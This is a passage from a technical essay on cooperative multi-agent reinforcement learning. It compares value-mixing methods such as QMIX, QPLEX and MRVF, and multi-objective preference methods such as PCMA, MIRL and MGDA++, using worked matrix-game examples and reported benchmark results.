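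The crossing is such a case. If the cars act well from the next step on, the team's return is 8.5 when one car goes, 5.65 when both wait and −30 when both go. Red should go if blue waits, and wait if blue goes. When training samples all four combinations equally, the best monotonic fit assigns −30 to the collision and 7.55 to each of the other three combinations, which is the average of their returns. Under that fit, waiting is never worse for either car and is much better if the other car goes, so both cars wait at every step.

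### What the weights measure

A mixer learns to predict a team reward that is already defined. Its weights describe how much each agent contributes to that prediction, not how much each agent's objective counts toward the reward.

Suppose a designer uses the red car's score alone as the team reward. When red goes, the return is 5 if blue waits and −15 if blue goes. Blue's choice changes the return by 20, so a mixer that predicts well has to respond strongly to blue's Q-value. But the reward ignores the blue driver's time, so the trained policy will keep that driver waiting indefinitely, even though the mixer's weights make blue look like a key member of the team.

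Conversely, on an empty road, where blue's actions don't affect red, a good mixer may respond very little to one of the cars even if the team reward counts both drivers equally.

Even as a measure of contribution, the weights should be interpreted carefully, because they depend on the scale of each agent's Q-values. If blue's network doubled all its Q-values and the mixer halved blue's first-layer weights, every prediction and choice would stay the same.

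In Lee and colleagues' test problems, the team reward is the average of the agents' individual rewards, fixed before any mixing. Someone who wants blue's reward to count twice has to change that average, because retraining the mixer or using a more powerful one would only improve the prediction of the old average. MO-MIX, a mixing method for several objectives, also has to be given the preference weights as an input.

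Unlike preference weights trained to raise a weighted sum, a mixer's weights don't drift towards the objective that is easiest to score on, because training adjusts them to reduce prediction error and penalises overestimates as much as underestimates of the same size.

### The 3×3 game

The best-known test of these methods comes from the 2019 paper that introduced QTRAN. Two agents each choose A, B or C, once, and receive the same payoff:

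| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best result is 8, but playing A is costly unless the other agent does the same.

If training samples all nine cells equally, the best additive fit for a cell is its row's average plus its column's average minus the overall average. Row A and column A each average −5.33, the other rows and columns −4, and the whole table −4.44. The cell worth 8 is therefore estimated at −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22, and the four cells in which neither agent plays A at −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.56. In effect, each agent rates A by its average payoff with a partner who acts at random, so both rank A as their worst action and the team gets 0 instead of 8.

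QMIX can fail here as well, but the fit usually used to explain why is not the best monotonic one. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) presents as the best a fit that gives −12 to the cell worth 8 and the right value to all the others, for a total squared error of 20² = 400. A fit that gives 8 to the best cell and −6 to the other eight is also monotonic, has a total squared error of only 8 × 6² = 288, and picks the right pair.

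| Fit | Both play A | One plays A | Neither plays A | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 8 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Best additive fit | −6.22 | −4.89 | −3.56 | 455 |
| Monotonic fit in Rashid and colleagues | −12 | −12 | 0 | 400 |
| Monotonic fit that picks A | 8 | −6 | −6 | 288 |

On this table, a perfect fit to equally sampled cells would pick the 8. Their argument does hold if the payoffs change slightly. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which both agents playing B gives a reward of 3 and both playing C gives 5. The best monotonic fit to that version picks the 5, with a total error of 326, while the best monotonic fit that picks the 8 has a total error of 410.

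In practice, agents also don't sample the cells equally. They usually take the action they currently favour and occasionally a random one, which is called ε-greedy exploration. Suppose both agents favour B and act at random one time in ten. Each then plays A one time in thirty. Of every 59 rounds in which at least one agent plays A, on average 58 end in −12 because the other agent plays something else. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, trained QMIX with this kind of exploration on a version of the game where the reward for the best pair is 12 instead of 8. QMIX estimated the value of that pair at −12, and the team ended up with a reward of 0.

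### Three repairs and their costs

*Weighted QMIX* keeps the monotonic mixer but gives some errors less weight. In its idealised form, the error on the best joint action has full weight, and all other errors have a smaller weight α. Take the version of the game with 3 and 5 and set α to 0.1. The fit that picked the 5 valued the best cell at −8 instead of 8, a squared error of 16² = 256, and its other squared errors came to 70. Its weighted error is therefore 256 + 7 = 263. The fit that picks the 8 has no error on the best cell and a total of 410 on the others, so its weighted error is 41, which now makes it the better fit.

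Applying these weights requires already knowing the best joint action. A practical variant therefore gives full weight to any joint action whose value the mixer currently underestimates, since that action might be the best. Detecting underestimates requires a reliable estimate for comparison, so the method trains a second, unrestricted network for the joint Q-value alongside the mixer. Rashid and colleagues prove that both weightings recover the best joint action for a suitable α, under idealised conditions with a table of values and perfect fitting. In their experiments, the method solved a hunting task that QMIX failed to solve.

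QTRAN also trains an unrestricted joint network, alongside a VDN-style sum of the agents' values. The sum must equal the joint value for the agents' preferred combination of actions and be at least as high as the joint value for every other combination. In the 3×3 game, both agents could rate A at 4 and the other actions at 0. The sum is then 8 when both play A, 4 when one does and 0 when neither does. It matches the true payoff when both play A and is at least as high as the true payoff in every other cell. The sum is a poor prediction of the payoffs, but it leads both agents to choose A.

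An exact solution has to satisfy one condition for every joint action, which is hard to check, so QTRAN penalises violations in the sampled data instead. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues report that this loss is hard to optimise and that QTRAN does poorly on StarCraft as a result.

QPLEX, from 2021, changes the mixing formula so that the weights can depend on what all the agents do:

Q_tot = Σ max Qᵢ + Σ wᵢ(h, a) × (Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) − max Qᵢ), with every wᵢ ≥ 0

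"Max Qᵢ" is the Q-value of agent i's highest-valued action, so the second sum lowers the total whenever an agent chooses a lower-valued one. If each agent's Q-value is 4 for A and 0 for every other action, the total is 8 when both play A. When only one agent departs from A, a weight of 5 gives 8 − 5 × 4 = −12. When both do, weights of 1 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. QPLEX can therefore reproduce the whole table while still letting the agents act separately. In principle it can represent every function that meets the individual-global-max condition, but it needs a more complicated network.

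### Removing the restriction

Hu and colleagues instead let the weights be negative. A mixer could then predict the reward perfectly by multiplying an agent's Q-values by −1, but that agent would prefer its worst action. They argue that ε-greedy exploration prevents this. In games with a single state, the only case their argument covers, they say that a solution that predicts every payoff but ranks the actions wrongly is a saddle point of the training loss, so even a slight disturbance moves training away from it.

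That argument can't be right as it stands. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, so it is never negative. At a saddle point, the loss must fall in some direction, but when every prediction is exact, the loss is already zero and can't fall further. The solutions that worry us may be rare, or training may avoid them for another reason, but the proof doesn't show either.

The experiments don't depend on the proof. In the 3×3 game with a payoff of 12, the unrestricted mixer learned all nine payoffs and the agents chose A. In a second game, it found the payoff of 12, whereas QMIX reached only 10. It also did better than QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, averaged over five runs. For those harder tests, Hu and colleagues also computed the target from the next action the agents actually took, because the highest Q_tot isn't easy to find without the restriction,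 and gave the agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The lead over QMIX in those tests is therefore the combined effect of these two changes and removing the restriction.

### When training settles on the wrong pair

Tao and colleagues ask why the repaired methods still end up with poor choices so often. In all of them, the loss depends on which joint action the agents currently favour. Suppose the agents favour a certain joint action and are then trained until the loss stops falling. If they still favour it, that joint action is a *stable point*, and training can end there whether or not it is the best.

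QPLEX has stable points of this kind, including one in the original 3×3 game. Suppose both agents currently favour B. QPLEX never values another pair of actions above the pair the agents favour, so the cell worth 8 can't get a higher value than the one worth 0. The closest fit gives both of these cells 4 and all other cells their true values. The two remaining errors are equal and opposite, so they cancel, the values stop changing, and the team keeps playing B for 0.

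Weighted QMIX can have the opposite problem, in which the best joint action is not stable for any α. This happens in a smaller game than the one in Tao and colleagues. Agent 1 chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 7, and a risky one, which gives 8 if agent 2 cooperates and −12 otherwise. A monotonic mixer can make agent 1 favour the risky action only if it values that action at least as highly as the safe one even when agent 2 does not cooperate. The closest such fit assigns −2.5 to both the −12 and the 7, for a total squared error of 2 × 9.5² = 180.5. Making agent 1 favour the safe action only requires raising one 7 to 8, for an error of 1. None of these errors falls on the best joint action, so α scales them all equally, and the fit that favours the safe action has the lower error for any α.

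Their own method, multi-round value factorization (MRVF), lets the agents choose several times before they act. In the game with 3 and 5, the agents might pick the pair worth 5 in the first round. The second round counts only improvements on 5, so the cell worth 8 becomes 3 and every other cell becomes 0, which makes the best cell easy for a monotonic mixer to find. No pair improves on this in the third round, so the agents stop and play the pair from the second.

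Tao and colleagues tested this on random games in which all agents must agree on a code to earn a positive payoff. With three agents and five actions, only 5 of the 125 combinations have a positive payoff. MRVF found the best combination every time, QMIX earned close to the smallest positive payoff, and Weighted QMIX and QTRAN were in between. With five agents and eight actions, 8 of the 32,768 combinations have a positive payoff, and even MRVF often missed the best one. In a hunting task with eight predators, two had to strike together to earn a reward of 10, and a lone strike brought a penalty. All the methods did well without a penalty, but at a penalty of 5, the older ones had mostly learned never to strike.

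StarCraft gives a different picture. Tao and colleagues counted the scenarios in which each method came out best or worst, with ties allowed:

| Method | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| MRVF | 6 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

Plain QMIX did better than all three of its classic repairs, probably because one soldier's choice at one moment seldom ruins the result for everybody. In the battle of three against five, damage to the enemy accounts for 750 of the 1,000 points available, and it accumulates shot by shot. As a rough guide, the repairs are worth trying when one agent's failure to coordinate with the others causes a disaster, as at the crossing, and may do harm otherwise.

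MRVF also has a drawback when agents must act independently, because in each round every agent's network receives the whole team's choice from the previous round, and a joint network decides when to stop. The cars at the crossing would have to exchange their intentions several times before every move. Tao and colleagues attribute the gain on StarCraft mainly to this extra information. With N agents and K rounds, the computation grows as K(N + 1) instead of N. For eight agents and the three rounds they used, that is 27 units of computation instead of 8.

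### Keeping the second-best action in view

The target in these methods also changes during training. As the agents improve, their estimates of each action's value change, and a joint action that was second-best may become the best. Jo, Lee and Han (2026) demonstrate this in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with a game in which the reward is 8 if both agents play A, 7 if both play B and 6 if both play C. They trained the agents until they settled, then swapped the rewards for A and C. Weighted QMIX had found A but did not switch to C. QMIX failed both before and after the swap.

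S2Q trains several mixers one after another. The main mixer learns to find the best joint action. The second learns from the same targets, but with the value of that action lowered, so it finds the second-best action, and a third mixer finds the third-best. During training, the agents try all three actions, choosing the more promising ones more often. When the payoffs changed, one of the extra mixers had already found C, and the main mixer then switched to it.

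Jo and colleagues compared the methods on six hard StarCraft maps with five random seeds. S2Q won 73.4% of its battles on average and QMIX 43.9%. They also removed parts of the method to see which of them mattered:

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full S2Q | 73.4% |
| Without the weighted loss and unrestricted network | 70.6% |
| Agents only ever act on the main mixer | 55.2% |
| Agents choose among the mixers at random | 48.1% |
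| Each agent chooses a mixer independently | 46.2% |
| QMIX | 43.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from how the agents explore. Removing the part borrowed from Weighted QMIX lowers performance by about three percentage points. Nearly all of the gain disappears if the agents follow different mixers, because one agent then tries its half of plan B while another tries its half of plan C. The agents must communicate during training to follow the same mixer, but once trained they use only the main mixer and don't need to communicate. Adding mixers also takes more computation and memory, and a fourth one made the results less stable in the scenario Jo and colleagues examined.

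### Mixing without new experience

All the training described so far lets the agents try out actions. In *offline* training they learn only from a fixed set of recordings, for example because experiments with real vehicles would be too dangerous. Offline researchers have mostly used VDN's sum or a single central critic, since nonlinear mixers tended to become unstable.

Lee and colleagues traced the instability using recordings of expert behaviour on a simulated robot task. The value estimates levelled off with VDN or separate critics, but grew exponentially with a monotonic mixer. The target contains the mixer's own prediction for the next step, so an error in that prediction carries into the next update. In the forward pass above, an error of 1 in red's Q-value becomes 1.68 in Q_tot, and discounting by 0.9 only reduces it to 1.52. If this happens at every step, each update enlarges the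 error it was meant to remove. The policies add to the problem because they learn to choose actions whose values are too high, and no new experience corrects them.

To fix this, Lee and colleagues rescale the values used in the loss. For each batch, they subtract the mean of Q_tot from both the prediction and the target, then divide both by σ, the average distance of Q_tot from its mean. Training treats the mean and σ as constants, so the new loss is the old one divided by σ². The best prediction for a given target stays the same, but the training steps towards it no longer grow with the size of the values. With this change, the estimates stayed bounded and the agents performed about as well as the experts in the recordings.

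They then compared the stabilised mixer with VDN, a central critic and fully separate critics in 16,384 training runs. The runs covered four continuous-control tasks, three ways of learning values and two ways of deriving a policy from them. The mixer was best or second best in 17 of 24 comparisons. With four methods, 12 would be expected by chance, so the advantage is real but not overwhelming. The comparisons use the best return each combination achieved, which reflects a method's potential more than its usual performance. On StarCraft recordings, the four approaches were about equal in the original version of the benchmark, and the mixer led in a newer version with more randomness.

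The method used to train the policy from the values mattered about as much as the mixer. Copying recorded actions, with a preference for those with a high advantage, was more reliable than choosing actions to maximise the value, which may move the policy away from the recorded behaviour. Even a small departure by one agent can produce a combination of actions absent from the data. Lee and colleagues add that their test problems have frequent rewards and agents that depend only weakly on one another, so the tasks in which a nonlinear mixer should help most are still largely untested offline.

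## Learning how much each agent should weigh each objective

*MO-MIX* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) extends QMIX from a single team reward to one with several entries, such as speed and safety. Each agent's network takes the preference weights as an extra input and estimates a separate Q-value for each objective. Parallel mixers, one per objective, then combine the agents' values. Each agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum of its own Q-values. Training covers many different weights, so the same trained team can be used with any of them.

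Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that MO-MIX can't handle continuous actions, such as a steering angle, and that it needs a strong form of the individual-global-max condition. An example shows why the condition is stronger here than in QMIX. Suppose the two objectives have equal weights and a different action would change the red car's values from (2, 2) to (5, 0). The car switches because its weighted sum rises from 2 to 2.5. But if the second objective's mixer responds twice as strongly to the red car's value as the first one does, the team's weighted value changes by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 × 2 = −0.5, so the switch hurts the team even though both mixers are monotonic.

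All the agents in MO-MIX share one set of weights, which the user supplies. Several newer methods also use an externally specified team criterion, but they learn separate weights for each agent.

### Why agents may need different weights

Wang and colleagues give the example of two cars at an intersection without traffic lights. The team's objective is the same throughout, but the outcome depends on how each car weighs speed against safety. If both put most of the weight on speed, they collide. If both put most of it on safety, they both wait. If one puts more weight on speed and the other on safety, the first goes and the second lets it pass.

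Given enough experience, two cars with separate policies can learn "red goes, blue waits" from a shared team reward, even if both use the same weights. Different weights make this easier to learn, and they help most when the team reward is too rare to learn from.

The benefit is easy to see in Cooperative Spread, a test task in which two agents have to end up on two different landmarks. Success is rare at the start of training, so each agent also gets two guiding rewards, minus its distance to landmark 1 and minus its distance to landmark 2. If the landmarks are ten metres apart and the two distances are weighted equally, an agent on landmark 1 scores −(0 + 10)/2 = −5, and an agent halfway between the landmarks scores −(5 + 5)/2 = −5. The guiding rewards therefore draw each agent to the line between the landmarks but give it no reason to go to either end.

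With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, landmark 1 scores −4, the halfway point −5 and landmark 2 −6, so the agent heads for landmark 1. Any difference between the weights, however slight, sends the agent to the landmark with the larger weight. But if both agents have the same unequal weights, they go to the same landmark, so their weights need to favour different landmarks.

The guiding objectives, such as being close to landmark 1, are useful only as hints about how to earn the team reward, which remains the criterion. In the earlier examples, by contrast, the objectives were things that people wanted.

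### PCMA: learning preferences from the team reward

In Wang and colleagues' Preference Coordinated Multi-agent Policy Optimization (PCMA), a network called the *planner* reads an agent's observation at every step and outputs one positive number per objective. These numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The agent draws its preference weights pᵢ from this distribution. For example, outputs of 8 and 2 give weights that average 0.8 and 0.2, while outputs of 80 and 20 give the same averages with much less variation. The agent's policy then picks an action based on both the observation and the weights.

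After each batch of steps, the critics evaluate what happened. One critic estimates A_team, the advantage in terms of the team reward. Each agent also has its own critic, which estimates a list of advantages A_ind, one for each guiding objective. PPO trains the policy on

Aᵢ = A_team + λ₂ (pᵢ · A_ind)

where the dot stands for the weighted sum and λ₂ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose that an action hurts the team slightly, with A_team = −0.3, but looks good on the first guiding objective, with A_ind = (2, −1). An agent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gets a guiding advantage of 1.4. With λ₂ at 0.2, the total is −0.3 + 0.28 = −0.02, and training still discourages the action a little. With λ₂ at 0.5, the total is +0.4, and training encourages an action that harms the team.

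The planner has a separate training signal, which consists of A_team and a bonus for diversity, λ₁D, where

D = (1 / 2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ|²

and N is the number of agents. D is zero if all the agents have the same weights. For two agents with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 0.5. The preference weights don't enter into A_team, so the planner gains nothing by moving weight to whichever objective is easiest to score on, which is how weights collapse when training adjusts them to raise their own weighted sum. The updates to the critics, the policy and the planner complete one round, and the agents go back to gathering experience.

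In the tests, PCMA had the best or joint best success rate on every task that has one:

| Task | IPPO | MADDPG | MAPPO | PCMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Spread | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Safe Predator-Prey | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Catch (four drones) | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| StarCraft, 3m | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft, 8m | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

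MADDPG is an older method that also trains with centralised critics. The figures are averages over three random seeds, too few to tell whether the smaller differences are real. On 8m, MAPPO's standard deviation was 0.16, more than twice the gap between its average and PCMA's. In a task where three walking robots carry a package, the robots covered 94 units of distance with PCMA and 71 with MAPPO, but both results varied by more than 20 units between runs.

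The choice of baselines is a bigger problem. All three weight the guiding rewards equally, and in Cooperative Spread equal weights are the ones that give no guidance between the landmarks. A designer could set unequal weights by hand, such as 0.6 and 0.4 for one agent and the reverse for the other. Without that baseline, the results don't show whether learning the weights helps beyond making them different.

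Wang and colleagues tested two other ways of choosing the weights in Cooperative Spread. One draws each agent's weights at random, and the other gives every agent the average of all the agents' weights. They conclude that the planner does more than add random variety. They also found that setting λ₁ to 0.1 or 0.2 sped up early learning compared with no diversity bonus, while 0.5 slowed it down. Training was stable with λ₂ at 0.1 or 0.2 but became unstable at 0.5. All these tests used one task, in which the agents must do different things to succeed. In a task where they should all do the same thing, the diversity bonus could well hinder them.

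### The crossing in a driving simulator

Wang and colleagues also tested the idea at an intersection without traffic lights in CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to ten learning cars at a time. Each car follows a fixed route and controls only its target speed, between 0 and 45 km/h. With no right-of-way rule or automatic braking, a high collision rate is to be expected.

This version builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard single-agent method, and leaves out the Dirichlet planner. Cars from the north and east start with weights of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on safety, and cars from the south and west start with the reverse. A learned adjustment then shifts these weights as each car drives. In a second setting, an extra loss term pushes the two groups' weights to stay at least 0.25 apart.

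| Method | Cars that finish | Cars that collide | Finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, first setting | 68.6% | 31.4% | 1,692 |
| PCMA, first setting | 69.6% | 30.4% | 1,716 |
| SAC, second setting | 67.9% | 32.1% | 1,674 |
| PCMA, weights kept apart | 68.0% | 23.3% | 1,192 |

In the first setting, PCMA and plain SAC are practically tied. Separate weights cut collisions by about nine percentage points, but 29% fewer cars got through per hour. The collision figure varied by 8.3 points between the three seeds. Separate weights seem to have made traffic more cautious here, which may be what a city wants, but they traded speed for safety rather than improving both.

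### Does diversity help by itself?

PCMA comes with a theorem that links diverse preferences to better team results. Its main quantity is bᵢₖ, which compares two directions in which agent i's policy could change, the one that raises the team return and the one that raises the agent's own objective k. Mathematically, it is the inner product of the two gradients. It is positive if pursuing objective k also helps the team, at least for a small step. After one small update with step size η, the team return rises by about

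η × (Σ |∇ᵢ J_team|² + Σ pᵢ · bᵢ)

where ∇ᵢ J_team is the gradient of the team return for agent i's policy, bᵢ is the list of agent i's values bᵢₖ, and both sums run over the agents. The second sum is large if the agents put their weight on the objectives through which they help the team most.

To link this to diversity, Wang and colleagues assume that whenever an agent's weights differ from the average agent's, the difference favors the objectives where that agent helps more than average. Under that assumption, more diversity means a larger improvement. But they are assuming most of the conclusion, since a designer would want to know whether the differences in weights match what helps the team.

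An example from the paper's appendix makes the point well. Two agents choose positions on a line, and the team does best with agent 1 at 0.5 and agent 2 at −0.5. Two guiding objectives pull each agent towards +1 and −1. The agents settle in different places depending on their weights for these two objectives:

| Agent 1's weights | Agent 2's weights | Positions | Team return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
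| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 and −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0 and 0 | 0.25 |

The last two rows are equally diverse (D = 0.125), but one reaches the optimum and the other does worse than identical weights. The planner receives the same diversity bonus for both, so it can distinguish them only through A_team. That signal is weak when the team reward is rare, as it is in the tasks PCMA is meant for.

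A simpler solution to the example is to drop the guiding rewards. Agents that follow the team return alone also settle at 0.5 and −0.5, so the well-chosen weights only undo a distortion that the guiding rewards introduced. In a realistic task, agents may need guiding rewards to find the team reward, but the guidance could be reduced once they succeed regularly.

If all the agents help the team in exactly the same way, no difference in their weights can satisfy the assumption. The bonus then pushes at least some agents away from the best weights with no benefit.

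A second theorem concerns stability. Changing the weights moves the target, meaning the policies that the agents should settle on. Suppose each update leaves a fraction ρ of the distance to the target, the target moves by at most C for each unit of change in the weights, and the weights change by at most δ between updates. The policies then end up within Cδ/(1 − ρ) of the target. If ρ is 0.9 and C is 1, that bound is 10δ. The result supports changing the weights slowly, but PCMA draws new weights at every step, and these can jump. The theorem therefore fits the slowly changing planner better than the weights that the agents actually use.

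### MIRL: judging preferences by later results

PCMA's theorem assumes that preferences align with what helps the team. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) measures that alignment instead. In its method, MIRL, a user sets fixed preference weights for the team, such as 0.35 for completing the task and 0.65 for saving energy, and these weights define success. Each agent also has its own weights, which affect only how it learns.

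One round of training has five steps:

1. The agents act, and a central critic estimates the team's Q-value separately for each objective.
2. MIRL makes COMA's comparison with the agent's average action separately for each objective, which gives each agent a list of credits. With continuous actions, eight sampled alternatives stand in for the average.
3. MIRL combines each agent's credits using the agent's own weights and updates the policies.
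4. The agents act again with the updated policies. MIRL computes new credits and combines them using the team's weights.
5. MIRL changes each agent's own weights in the direction that would have made the update in step 3 more useful by the standard of step 4.

The last step uses a *meta-gradient*, a gradient that passes through a learning update. Let gₖ be the policy change that agent i's credit for objective k calls for, and let G be the change that would most improve the team's result on the new experience. MIRL stores an unrestricted number ηₖ for each objective and turns these numbers into positive weights ωₖ that sum to one. Leaving out constant factors, ηₖ changes in proportion to

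ωₖ × (gₖ · G − Σⱼ ωⱼ gⱼ · G)

An objective gains weight if following it helps the team more than following the agent's current mixture does. Suppose an agent weights task and energy equally, and the inner product with G is 3 for the task direction and 1 for the energy direction. The mixture scores 2, so the number for the task rises by 0.5 and the number for energy falls by 0.5. If both directions helped equally, the weights wouldn't change. As in PCMA, the agent can't improve its score by changing what counts as success, because step 4 uses the team's fixed weights.

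Xia and Herrmann count only the effect of the latest update, which saves much computation but biases the method toward short-term gains. Suppose that the team values both objectives equally, and one agent's directions are (4, 0) for the task and (0, 1) for energy. G is then roughly (2, 0.5), and the inner products are 8 and 0.5, so the method shifts weight to the task. Following the task alone would improve the team's result by 8, compared with 4.25 for equal weights, but it also takes a step almost twice as long. Per unit of length, equal weights do slightly better, at 2.06 against 2. Part of what MIRL learns may therefore be a higher learning rate for whichever objective currently has the larger gradient.

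The method's static version, MIRL-S, learns one set of weights per agent. In the dynamic version, MIRL-D, a network computes new weights at every step from what the agent has observed so far, and the policy receives them as an input.

Xia and Herrmann tested both on four small simulated tasks, with task success and energy use as the objectives. Spread, Formation and Line have three agents that must arrange themselves in certain ways. Reference has two, and each has to tell the other where to go. All the methods except MO-MIX trained a separate team for each of 21 sets of team weights, with five million steps in total. The table gives the *hypervolume*, which measures how large a region of outcomes the resulting set of policies covers, averaged over three seeds:

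| Task | MO-MIX | PPO with central Q-critic | MO-COMA | MIRL-S | MIRL-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1,213 | 1,512 | 1,570 | 1,581 | 1,595 |
| Formation | 1,526 | 1,975 | 2,179 | 2,187 | 2,196 |
| Line | 1,239 | 1,697 | 1,959 | 1,957 | 1,966 |
| Reference | 2,016 | 2,413 | 2,567 | 2,587 | 2,587 |

MO-COMA is MIRL without the learned preferences. It keeps the separate credits for each objective and combines them with the team's weights. It beats PPO by 4% to 15%, and MIRL-D adds a further 0.4% to 1.6%. On Line, the static version of MIRL is slightly behind MO-COMA. On Spread, where Xia and Herrmann see the clearest gain, MIRL-D leads MO-COMA by 24 points, but MIRL-D's results vary by 20 points between seeds.

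So most of the improvement comes from better credit assignment, and the contribution of the learned weights is small and uncertain. However, MIRL did at least as well as MO-COMA on nearly everything with the same number of steps, even though it has to gather a second batch of experience for every update.

On Line, the three agents started with nearly the same weights, which diverged during training. On Spread, the dynamic version changed the weights within a single episode. Xia and Herrmann acknowledge that they can't tell from these tasks whether such differences correspond to distinct roles. They tested only two objectives and at most three agents, so it is unknown whether the weights would matter more in a larger team with a real division of labour.

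The low scores for MO-MIX are only weak evidence against its central idea. MO-MIX normally trains one network to handle every weighting of the objectives, which is harder within the same training budget. Xia and Herrmann also had to limit its agents to five discrete movements, while agents trained with the other methods could move freely.

### Computing weights from gradients

PCMA and MIRL learn weights gradually. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri introduced in 2012, computes new ones for every update. As *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) explains, it picks the weights λ that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

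minimise |λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₘgₘ|², with every λₖ ≥ 0 and a sum of 1

Here gₖ is the direction that most improves objective k. For two objectives with gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1), the squared length is 4λ² + (1 − λ)², which is smallest at λ = 0.2. This gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and a combined direction of (0.4, 0.8). A small step in this direction improves each objective in proportion to the inner product of the direction and that objective's gradient. The inner products are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so both objectives improve equally. With equal weights, the direction would be (1, 0.5) and the inner products would be 2 and 0.5.

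MGDA is most useful when the gradients conflict. If the gradients of two objectives are (4, 0) and (−1, 1), equal weights give the direction (1.5, 0.5), which improves the first objective by 6 and worsens the second by 1. MGDA chooses weights of about 0.23 and 0.77 and improves both by about 0.6. It stops when no direction improves every objective.

An objective gets a large weight because its gradient is short, perhaps only because of its units, so the weights don't express anybody's priorities. If we record the second objective in tenths of its original unit, its gradient becomes (0, 10), its weight drops from 0.8 to about 0.04, and the direction changes to (1.92, 0.38). Both objectives still improve equally in the recorded units, but in the original units the first now improves ten times as much as the second.

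MGDA requires that no objective get worse, so the starting point matters a lot. In the commuter example, a run that starts at "always X", which saves four minutes for red and none for blue, stays there because any help for blue would reduce red's savings. *FERERO* (2024) notes that convergence to such a point doesn't by itself show a theoretical advantage over fixed weights.

In reinforcement learning, the gradients are also noisy estimates, and the noise doesn't average out of the directions MGDA computes. Suppose the true second gradient is (0, 1), but half of the batches give (0, 0.5) and the other half give (0, 1.5). MGDA's directions then average about (0.42, 0.72) instead of (0.4, 0.8).

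### MGDA with several agents

*Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Le and Ta, 2024) treats each agent's reward as an objective and has every agent use MGDA to weigh all of them. The motivating example is a game in which each player's choice affects only the other player's reward. If player 1 picks A, player 2 gets 2, and if player 2 picks A, player 1 gets 1. Picking B gives the other player nothing. Because a player's own reward doesn't depend on its own action, every action has zero advantage, and players that consider only their own rewards don't learn to pick A. Players that also consider each other's rewards can learn to pick it.

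Plain MGDA can stall the other agents' learning once one agent has learned its task. The gradient of that agent's reward shrinks towards zero, and the shortest combined gradient then consists almost entirely of that small gradient. With gradients of (0.01, 0) and (0, 1), the first gets a weight of 0.9999, and the second agent improves by about 0.0001 instead of the 1 it would gain from following its own gradient alone. Le and Ta point out that adding an objective that never changes would stop MGDA from learning anything. The algorithm gets stuck at what they call a *weak* Pareto optimum, where no change would help every agent but some change might still help one agent without hurting the others.

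Their remedy, MGDA++, ignores any gradient whose length is below a small threshold and computes the weights from the others. They prove that it reaches a proper Pareto optimum, or comes as close to one as desired, for two objectives with smooth, bowl-shaped loss functions. Neural network policies don't meet that condition, so evidence that MGDA++ works for them has to come from experiments.

The experiments use small grid worlds in which an agent earns 10 for reaching its goal and loses 0.1 for every collision. In Door, agent 2 has to hold a door open for agent 1 and gains nothing by it. In Two Corridors, the agents have separate tasks, one harder than the other. In Two Rooms, agent 1 has to let agent 2 out first and depends on agent 2 to return the favour. The table gives the two agents' average returns over three seeds:

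| Scenario | MAPPO, own reward only | MGDA | MGDA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0 and 0 | 9.9 and −6.9 | 10 and 0 |
| Two Corridors | 10 and 10 | 10 and −1.1 | 10 and 10 |
| Two Rooms | 0 and 0 | 10 and −17.7 | 10 and 9.8 |

In Two Corridors, which requires no cooperation, selfish learning succeeded but plain MGDA failed because it stopped once the agent with the easier task had finished learning. MGDA++ solved all three scenarios. In a fourth scenario, where three agents could block another's way, the blocked agent averaged 3.3, as one success in three runs would give.

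Le and Ta omit an obvious baseline, a team reward. In all the methods they compare with MGDA++, except plain MGDA, each agent pursues only its own reward. In plain MGDA, agents also weigh each other's rewards. Training both agents on the sum of their rewards would also give agent 2 a reason to hold the door, and it would solve the two-player game above, without computing any weights. Any advantage of MGDA++ over this baseline would have to appear where maximizing the sum makes one agent worse off for another's benefit, and these scenarios contain no such conflict.

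### Using the Pareto front itself

Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2024), in *Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems*, avoid preference weights altogether. They evolve a population of 100 teams, each with ten policies that steer simulated rovers towards two types of target, and each type counts as one objective. The credit of a single policy, D_MO, is the hypervolume that the front loses if a rover that never moves takes that policy's place:

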